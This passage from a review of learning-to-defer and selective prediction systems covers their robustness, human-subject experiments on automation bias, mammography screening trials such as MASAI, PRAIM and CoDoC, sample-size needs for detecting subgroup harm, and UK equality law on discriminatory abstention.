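Here τⱼ is the total cost of all the decision-makers except j, and Φⱼ is a loss that is small when the rule clearly picks j. If the model and one doctor are wrong about a case and a second doctor is right, their costs are 1, 1 and 0, so the values of τ are 1, 1 and 2. Training therefore pushes the rule most strongly towards the doctor who is right. Δⱼ lists the differences between j's score and the others', and x′ is any version of the input the attacker could produce. The last part of the formula penalizes a rule whose scores shift when the input changes slightly, and ν sets the size of the penalty. Sournac and colleagues protect a classifier's confidence in a similar way.

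Montreuil and colleagues proved that, under attack, the system's excess loss (its loss beyond the lowest achievable) is at most the model's own excess error plus a constant times the excess in the rule's training loss. This holds only if the available rules are flexible enough. In particular, for every input, some rule must keep the scores a minimum distance apart under all the allowed changes. Like Kalita and Singh's guarantee, this one applies to the average over all cases, so a small group could still have high losses.

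In a test on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the system could choose between a model and three simulated experts.

| Accuracy | Existing method | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that misdirects cases | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that sends cases to the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD reduced performance on unaltered images by 5.8 points, so it is worth using only if attacks are common enough. The figures also depend on the assumption that the altered image affects the deferral rule but not the answers of the model or the experts. This is plausible for a doctor, who may not notice such a small change, but a classifier given the same image could easily make a mistake. Montreuil and colleagues leave protection of the classifier to separate defences. They report no results for groups of people.

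### What the simulations assume about people

All these simulations assume that people decide deferred cases as they would have without the AI. Madras and colleagues treat the human as a fixed, unknown function, and Montreuil and colleagues keep every expert's answers the same no matter which cases the deferral rule sends them. Even the crowdworkers judged their tweets before there was a system to defer to them.

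But deferral changes a doctor's work. The doctor may see mostly difficult cases, know that the system has declined to decide them, and have more or less time for each. Experiments with human decision-makers test whether these changes affect their decisions. In the example with two groups, the comparison rule defers group A because the doctors were previously right on 95% of its cases. If their accuracy on the deferred cases fell below 90%, group A would be worse off than with the model alone, and a rule trained on the doctors' earlier decisions would keep sending them the same cases.

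## Experiments with human decision-makers

Experiments can test whether deferral changes people's decisions by comparing their errors on similar cases with and without a model's output, or with different messages about it.

### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to make treatment decisions for written cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty in breathing. The cases came from 45 real patients and included a chest X-ray and laboratory results. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the lung disease COPD, any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. An AI model gave each condition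 a score from 0 to 100.

Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician treat three patients without AI and then six with it. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores. For the other 134, the system withheld the scores that were likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The team chose these scores using the patients' diagnoses, which at least four physicians had established from the medical records. They selected 28 of the 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. But the design has the advantage of separating clinicians' reactions from the quality of the abstention rule.

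The table shows the results for these 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, when the patient needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, when the patient did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the patient had the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
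| False diagnoses, when the patient did not | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. Unnecessary treatments fell back to about their original rate, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that for these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. However, clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed almost as many treatments, so withholding the predictions added little to this harm.

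The evidence for a lasting loss of accuracy is weaker. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, recovered almost completely, to 62%. The remaining 7-point loss in treatment accuracy was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. Each clinician made only about two of the relevant decisions without AI. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions was randomized, but the published significance tests compare each version only with the cases without AI.

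Withholding predictions still gave the best results overall. Both groups of clinicians saw the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right. Treatment accuracy on these rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with withheld scores. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the misleading scores withheld.

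### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, but that may not have prevented the misunderstanding. The diagnoses fit this explanation well, because clinicians were less likely to diagnose a condition when the model deferred on it than when they had no AI, whether or not the patient had the condition. The treatments fit less well, because unnecessary treatments did not fall below their original rate.

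Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may think mainly about pneumonia. This could not happen in a system that answers only one question per patient.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, withholding predictions raised missed treatments from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%, and treatment accuracy returned to its original 61%. Experienced users may better understand what a withheld prediction means. They were also older, more often male, and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose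 by 10 to 11 points in both professional groups. All these comparisons are exploratory, and the study was too small to test them formally.

### What people learn about the deferral

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how the message shown to people affects their accuracy. In the experiment, 198 online participants judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. The table shows their accuracy. The two approximate figures were calculated from the published averages.

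| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

Participants were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people took.

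Predictions did harm because people and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. People were right about 66% of the time when the model was right, and about 50% of the time when it was wrong. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. In both cases, roughly one in six of the people who would have disagreed with the model adopted its answer. The loss was larger than the gain because more people disagreed with the model when it was wrong.

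From these figures, one can estimate when a prediction is worth showing. If the model is right on a share p of the deferred cases, the average change in accuracy is

5.1p − 8.7(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 63%. The model was right on exactly half of the photographs in the experiment, by design, and on 58% of all those it deferred. A hospital would need its own figures, because its doctors may be easier or harder to sway.

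The experiment also bears on the two designs that Sargeant and colleagues compare, selective abstention and selective friction. Telling people about the deferral resembles abstention if the prediction is hidden and friction, which Sargeant and colleagues prefer, if it is shown. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with abstention. But Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results hold for other data or for people with more expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but otherwise reacted somewhat differently to the messages.

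Knowing that the model had deferred helped people find animals, whereas clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred. These results need not conflict. Participants in the wildlife study answered a single question about each photograph, so there were no other scores to distract them. They also knew throughout that an AI was involved, so the "deferral not mentioned" condition was different from working without AI.

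### When most deferred cases belong to one class

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38%, 46% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

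If 3.2% of new images show a collapsed lung, collapsed lungs would make up only 12% to 16% of the images deferred to the doctor. A class usually has to be rare in training but common in use to make up most of the deferred cases. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation in a set of galaxy photographs by removing most examples of one class from the training data. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the three methods, and to 67% with the third. Something similar could happen in a clinic whose patients often have a disease that the training data hardly covered.

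In the second experiment, 226 people recruited online classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Pesenti and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three mixes of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. They told participants that an AI had passed the images to a human, but not how many of each kind to expect, and gave them no feedback. The approximate figures in the table are derived from the published averages.

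| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | About 77% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | About 64% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was more common. Pesenti and colleagues think this may be the test-taker's effect, which psychologists know from multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may doubt the sixth "B" and change it, because such a run seems unlikely. Similarly, someone who has called ten galaxies smooth may start to look for a non-smooth one. The accuracy figures imply that people shown a set that was 90% smooth galaxies called about 43% of the whole set non-smooth. Had they been as accurate as the group shown equal numbers of each class, they would have called about 33% non-smooth.

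People who search for something rare tend to miss it. Researchers have found this prevalence effect among airport security staff and in breast cancer screening. Here, it would have lowered accuracy on the rare class, but accuracy rose from about 77% to 86% for non-smooth galaxies. The rise for smooth ones, from 72% to 79%, was not statistically significant.

Pesenti and colleagues also found that, in the unbalanced mixes, switches from one answer to the other were less often correct when they followed a long run of identical answers. They see this as tentative support for the test-taker's effect, but it could arise even if people judged every image independently. When 90% of the galaxies are smooth, the accuracy figures imply that a "smooth" answer is correct about 98% of the time and a "non-smooth" answer only about 20%. Long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so the switches that end them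 mostly go to "non-smooth" and are usually wrong.

The difference in accuracy between the three mixes is therefore better evidence, although it doesn't show the cause. For example, people who see mostly smooth galaxies may become more sensitive to faint irregularities and start to count them as structure.

These results may not apply to experts. The participants had seen only twelve example images and four practice images, and had no experience of how common each kind of galaxy is. A radiologist knows that most chest X-rays show no collapsed lung, and probably expects a different mix of cases than the participants did. If errors come from a mismatch between the expected and actual mix, a radiologist could err in either direction. The prevalence effect occurs among trained staff, so a doctor might well miss the rare class. The experiment is good evidence that the mix of deferred cases can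 change people's accuracy, but weak evidence of how it would change a doctor's. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, but did not test whether this helps.

### Prediction sets help some groups more than others

Equalizing conformal coverage across groups gives larger prediction sets to the group that is harder for the model to classify. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested how this affects people who use the sets. They recruited 600 participants for three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying it from a short biography, and recognizing an emotion in an actor's voice.

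In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw prediction sets built with one threshold for everybody, 50 saw sets built with a separate threshold for each group, and the last 50 saw sets built by a non-conformal method. The sets were designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

The table gives the factor by which each of the two kinds of conformal set multiplied the odds of a right answer. If people working alone are right 60% of the time, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A factor of 1.43 would raise their accuracy to 68%, and a factor of 1.12 would raise it to 63%. A factor below 1 means that people did worse with the sets than without them.

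| Task | Group judged | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| | Unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Occupation from biography | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Emotion from voice | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Separate thresholds made the benefit more unequal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, which shows the mechanism most clearly, equalizing conformal coverage increased the largest difference in average set size between age groups from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. A long list of occupations is little help to someone who has seen a photograph for one second. Younger people were easiest to classify for both the participants and the model, so the sets helped most with the group that needed the least help, and the accuracy gap widened.

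However, benefits can become more unequal without widening the accuracy gap. The sets for biographies helped more with men's biographies when one threshold was used, but more with women's when the thresholds were separate. If people working alone were less accurate on women's biographies, a larger benefit for women could narrow the gap. Cresswell and colleagues measure unequal improvement, which counts against a method even when it narrows the gap.

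Small samples also limit the evidence. Neither factor below 1 was statistically significant. If the choice of threshold made no difference to the inequality, the results of all three tasks would still be in the predicted direction by chance about one time in eight.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of equal average size instead, although the harder group's sets will then usually contain the true label less often. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later tested more methods, with language models in place of human participants, and also found that more equal set sizes went with more equal benefits. The language models reproduced the main pattern of the human experiment, in which separate thresholds did worse than a single one, but these results are not new evidence about people.

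### Whether human overseers correct discrimination

A hospital or bank may also rely on its staff to notice when a model treats a group unfairly. According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), few empirical studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one such comparison. In the experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between job or loan applicants.

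The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more for choosing people who had solved more sums or repaid more. About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" AI that was not given either.

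| Support | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the professionals did not correct the generic AI's discrimination, even though the instructions warned that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Their own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

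Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A model can therefore change the direction of discrimination even if people ignore most of its advice.

Overriding the AI did not improve the choices either. Lenders without AI chose applicants who repaid 109 units on average, about the same as random choice. Lenders with the generic AI got 110 units but would have got 120 by always following its recommendations. Lenders with the fair AI got 107 and would have got 115. The models had been trained on these same applicants, which probably made their recommendations look better than they would be for new people. A real recruiter or lender also knows more than the six facts shown in the experiment, and might have better reasons to disagree with the AI.

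In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that organizations should monitor final decisions, including overrides, for bias instead of relying on individual overseers. Their AI made a recommendation in every case, so the experiment does not test what happens when a model abstains.

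### How much people's behaviour changed

The table compares the results of the deferral experiments with what a simulation would have predicted from how people behaved without deferral, without the message, or with a balanced mix of cases.

| Experiment and measure | If behaviour had not changed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: correct treatments when the model deferred | 62% | 55% |
| Clinicians: missed treatments when the model deferred | 31% | 42% |
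| Wildlife: accuracy when people knew of the deferral | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Galaxies: accuracy when 90% were smooth | About 72.5% | 65% |
| Galaxies: accuracy when 90% were non-smooth | About 76.5% | 66% |

Changes of this size could make deferral the worse choice. In the earlier example with two groups, the doctors were only 5 points better than the model on group A, so a 7-point drop like the one estimated for treatments would leave these patients better off with the model.

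None of the deferral experiments, which concern diseases, animals and galaxies, report results by the sex, age or race of the people being judged. The experiments on prediction sets and on hiring and lending compare demographic groups, but the model never abstained in them.

Even if abstentions change doctors' behaviour in the same way for every patient, they can affect groups unequally when the classifier abstains more often for one group. The hospital's skin-lesion classifier abstains on 12.5% of lighter-skin lesions and 40% of darker-skin ones. Suppose these rates also apply to malignant lesions, and doctors miss 11 more of every 100 cancers on which the classifier abstains. The hospital would then miss 1.4 more of every 100 cancers on lighter skin and 4.4 more of every 100 on darker skin. To measure the actual difference, researchers would have to repeat the clinician experiment with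 enough patients from each group.

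## Evidence from clinics: new hospitals, trials and systems in use

A hospital that buys a model usually gets one trained on other hospitals' patients. The buyer's scanners, patients and their diseases may differ from those in the training data, and each difference can affect some groups more than others. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that are fair on one hospital's X-rays stay fair on X-rays from other hospitals.

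### Fair in one hospital, unfair in the next

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. Each network was trained to detect either fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any abnormality. The total comes from combining these tasks with four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points. The methods included ordinary training, GroupDRO and DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features contain as little information as possible about a patient's group. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

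Networks trained the ordinary way on the Boston X-rays missed an illness up to 30 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. The training methods GroupDRO and DANN could close such gaps with little loss in AUROC.

Networks that had performed well in Boston usually performed well on the new X-rays too, but their fairness often did not carry over. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for lung fluid by age to about −0.50 for a collapsed lung by sex and race.

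A gap changes when the move affects the two groups differently:

new gap = old gap + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

One network, trained in California to recognize X-rays without abnormalities, wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that no test on the Californian data could have revealed.

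The evidence on race comes from only one of the five datasets, the Californian one, because the others did not record it. Yang and colleagues chose the cut-off for a positive prediction separately for each dataset. A hospital can do this only after collecting enough diagnoses of its own, so a newly installed model might do worse than the models in the study.

For developers with data from only one hospital, the best choice on average was not the network with the smallest gap between patient groups at that hospital, but one whose internal features carried the least information about a patient's group. Such networks had smaller gaps in the new collections. On the task of recognizing normal X-rays, however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration between groups, which matters for deferral.

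The later paper *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer kind of model, trained on images and text together, missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public X-ray datasets. The gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. Fairness training may not work even at the hospital where a model was trained. A 2024 review by Xu, Li and colleagues, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, cites a comparison of ten fairness methods on nine medical datasets, in which none was significantly better than ordinary training.

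*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no systematic demographic disparities in Google's model on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. But when the team ran the model at 12 sites without letting it influence care, its scores had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibration.

A model used in a new hospital can pass difficult patients to a doctor, but Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalization* that the method that selects those patients may itself fail on unfamiliar data. It would then offer no protection to the patients who need it. The paper recommends that a human always take part when the outcome directly affects a patient.

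### Sorting by risk is different from deferral by uncertainty

In the largest clinical studies, a model helps decide how much attention radiologists give each mammogram. This resembles deferral, but it is based on the risk of cancer rather than the model's uncertainty. Suppose a model gives three women a 0.1%, 50% and 97% probability of cancer. Deferral by uncertainty would pass only the second woman to a radiologist, because the model is fairly sure about the other two. Sorting by risk would give extra attention to the second and third. Even when the model is very certain that a woman has cancer, a radiologist should still see her scan because so much depends on the result.

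Both rules give the first woman the least attention. If the model has wrongly given her a low probability, neither rule corrects the mistake.

### MASAI: the score sets the number of readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each examination. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to screening with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

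1. The model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists knew the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them.
4. The system flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

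The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

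| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI support raised detection by 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%) and cut the number of readings by 44%, almost entirely by omitting second readings. Only 3,800 women (7.2%) had a score of 10, although the developers had calibrated the model to give that score to about 10%.

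The result for interval cancers is less certain. The ratio between the two arms was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore narrowly met its aim of ruling out a rise of more than 20%, but it did not show a reduction, although ecancer describes the result as one. With so few interval cancers, equal rates in the two arms would have given an upper limit of about 1.35, so the trial met its aim only because the AI arm had fewer of them.

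The trial tested the system as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting, the marks or the radiologists' knowledge of the score. Hernström and colleagues explain that showing the score was meant to make radiologists more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women flagged as extra high risk, so they did not simply follow the score.

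In this trial, sorting by uncertainty would probably have selected much the same women as sorting by risk did. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies of the same software found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among examinations with a score of 10. If the share was 90% here, about 8% of the women with that score had a cancer found at screening, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the others. Uncertainty is highest at a risk of 50%, so the two rules would disagree only about women whose risk was well above that.

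A mammogram with a low AI score is read by only one person, so a cancer in it gets no second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found in stored Norwegian data that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score, both with the version used in MASAI and with a newer one. A second reader would not have caught all the rest, because many interval cancers show no clear signs on the earlier mammogram. But if one group's visible cancers get low scores more often, that group bears more of the harm from single reading.

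### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German PRAIM study used the model's confidence more directly. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and one or both could choose software with two AI features:

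- A "normal" tag appeared on scans that the model considered highly unsuspicious, which were 57% of the total.
- A safety net covered about 1.5% of scans, which the model considered highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look.

The model made no suggestion for the remaining scans. This is close to abstention, except that the radiologists also checked the cases where the model was confident.

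The safety net's alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of these women, and 204 turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers on scans that the AI had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. But these results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Without adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher with AI, and the recall rate was 16% higher instead of slightly lower.

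Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the pair of readers and for whether the model had tagged the scan as normal. Other methods of adjustment gave similar results. The researchers also tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), but the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this check could have missed a moderate bias.

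The tags seem to have affected how closely radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or alert, though normal scans may be easier to read. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. This difference is based on only 45 cancers and is not adjusted for who read which scans. Still, it is consistent with the experiment with written cases, in which leaving a condition out of the model's output made clinicians more likely to miss it.

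Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the scans that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers found on these scans. They do not report which groups those women belonged to, or how many interval cancers followed a normal tag.

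### CoDoC: learning when the clinician does better

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is closer to the learning-to-defer systems in the simulations. For each scan, it either accepts the diagnostic model's answer or passes the scan to clinicians, who work without AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) train it on the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*).

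From these facts, CoDoC estimates how much deferral would help at each score z. Let λ be the weight on finding cancers and 1 − λ the weight on avoiding false alarms. If the score is high enough for the model to predict cancer, the benefit of deferring is

(1 − λ) · P(z, clinician clears | no cancer) − λ · P(z, clinician misses | cancer)

The first term counts false alarms that the clinician would prevent, and the second counts cancers that the clinician would overlook. If the score is too low for the model to predict cancer, the benefit is

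λ · P(z, clinician finds | cancer) − (1 − λ) · P(z, clinician raises false alarm | no cancer)

CoDoC defers to the clinician when the calculated benefit of deferring is positive. Suppose λ = 0.5, 2% of healthy women have a certain high score and a clinician who would clear them, and 1.5% of women with cancer have the same score and a clinician who would miss the cancer. The benefit is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.25%, so the system defers. Because there are few past cancers, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Otherwise, a handful of cases could determine where deferral starts and stops.

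On stored scans of 25,856 British women from 2012 to 2015, the double reading then in use found 67.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of women without cancer. CoDoC, which deferred some cases to double reading, found 68.3% of cancers, correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial models. With the other two, no deferral rule that used only the model's score could have significantly improved the results.

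Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had read these scans years earlier, so the test, like the simulations, relies on the assumption that deferral does not change clinicians' decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option, in which the clinician receives the case with the AI's guidance.

CoDoC's rule also depends only on the score, so it treats two women with the same score alike even if clinicians are much better at reading one woman's type of breast tissue. A separate rule for each group would need more data. The rule's British training set contained 243 cancers, so a group making up 5% of patients would contribute about 12.

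### Which groups appear in the results

| Study | Results published by | No results by |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Age, breast density | Ethnicity, country of birth |
| PRAIM | Age, breast density, first or later screening | Ethnicity, country of birth |
| CoDoC (main results) | Country, type of clinical reading, diagnostic model | Age, breast density, ethnicity, country of birth |

The published subgroup results are mostly reassuring. In MASAI, the increase in the share of cancers found at screening was consistent across age and breast density. In PRAIM, detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup, though the 95% interval excluded zero only for women aged 60 to 69, women with non-dense breasts and women who had attended before. AI may have had a small downside for older women. In MASAI, the false-alarm rate was higher with AI from the age of 60, and in PRAIM, the recall rate was 4% higher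 for women aged 60 to 69, though this could be due to chance.

There is a large gap in the evidence on ethnicity. The MASAI team did not record it because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, do not routinely collect it. According to Hernström and colleagues, up to 35% of the women eligible for the trial had an immigrant background. The trial may therefore have included thousands of these women, but it could not show whether AI support helped them as much as it helped others.

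Research on fairness also has gaps. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covered 467 papers. Race or ethnicity appeared in 55.9% of them, sex or gender in 51.6% and age in 30.2%. Religion and sexual orientation, which affected language models' medical answers in the tests described earlier, each appeared in only one paper. Because all the papers were about fairness, these percentages do not show how often ordinary studies of clinical AI report results by group. All 467 used retrospective data, and two-thirds used only public datasets.

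### How many patients it takes to detect harm

Even if a trial records every patient's group, it may be too small to detect harm to a minority. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the women in a trial the size of MASAI. Each arm would contain about 2,650 of them, and about five of those in the standard-screening arm would develop an interval cancer. If the number were ten in the arm with AI support, chance could easily explain the difference.

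A standard approximation gives the number of women from the group needed in each arm:

n = 7.85 · (1/p₀ + 1/p₁) / (ln(p₁/p₀))²

Here p₀ is the rate of interval cancers with standard screening and p₁ the rate with AI. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The requirements below use MASAI's standard-screening rate of 1.76 per 1,000.

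| Increase in the group's interval cancers | Women needed from the group, both arms | Size of trial if the group is 5% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28,000 | 560,000 |
| 50% | 90,000 | 1.8 million |
| 20% | 490,000 | 9.8 million |

A trial could reduce its total size by recruiting a larger share of its participants from the group, but it would still need the same number of women from that group. It would need far fewer women to study outcomes that are more common than interval cancers, such as false alarms.

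A randomized trial can show whether a system causes harm, including harm from changes in how radiologists behave. The MASAI trial provides good evidence that the system it tested did not greatly increase interval cancers among Swedish women overall. It cannot rule out a large increase in a small group, because a benefit to the other women could offset that increase in the overall rate.

Observational studies can be larger than trials because they follow systems already in use. A group making up 5% of the women in PRAIM would have about 23,000 members, not far below the number needed to detect a doubling. But a larger sample does not remove bias. If radiologists use AI more often for one group's easier scans, that group will seem to benefit more than it does. Observational studies are more useful for noticing problems that a trial was too small to find, such as a sudden rise in missed cancers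 at one site.

Tests on stored scans need the fewest patients, because researchers can select cases with known cancers. To detect that a model finds 80% of one group's cancers but 65% of another's, they need about 135 cancers from each group. At roughly 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a screening study would have to include about 19,000 women from the smaller group to find that many. A hospital could run a stored-scan test before it drops the second reader for scans that the model scores low. The test would show whose cancers the model scores too low, but not how many of them the remaining radiologist would still find.

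## Legal analysis and audits: when abstention discriminates

A model can abstain more often for one group even if nobody intends it. Whether this is unlawful depends on how abstention affects people in that group and what the operator could have done instead. Sargeant and colleagues analysed this question under United Kingdom law in two hypothetical cases, one about consumer credit and the other about the risk of reoffending. The cases show what a claimant would have to prove and how a defendant could respond, but not how often abstention harms people.

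### From a neutral threshold to indirect discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 covers services to the public, such as lending, and public functions, such as policing. Its protected characteristics include race, sex, disability and age. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the Act allows almost no justification for it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. UK courts have generally required a criterion to match the characteristic very closely, as pregnancy matches being female, whereas the entropy of a prediction also depends on the quality and amount of data and on how well the model fits. Some legal scholars favour a broader test, so the point remains open.

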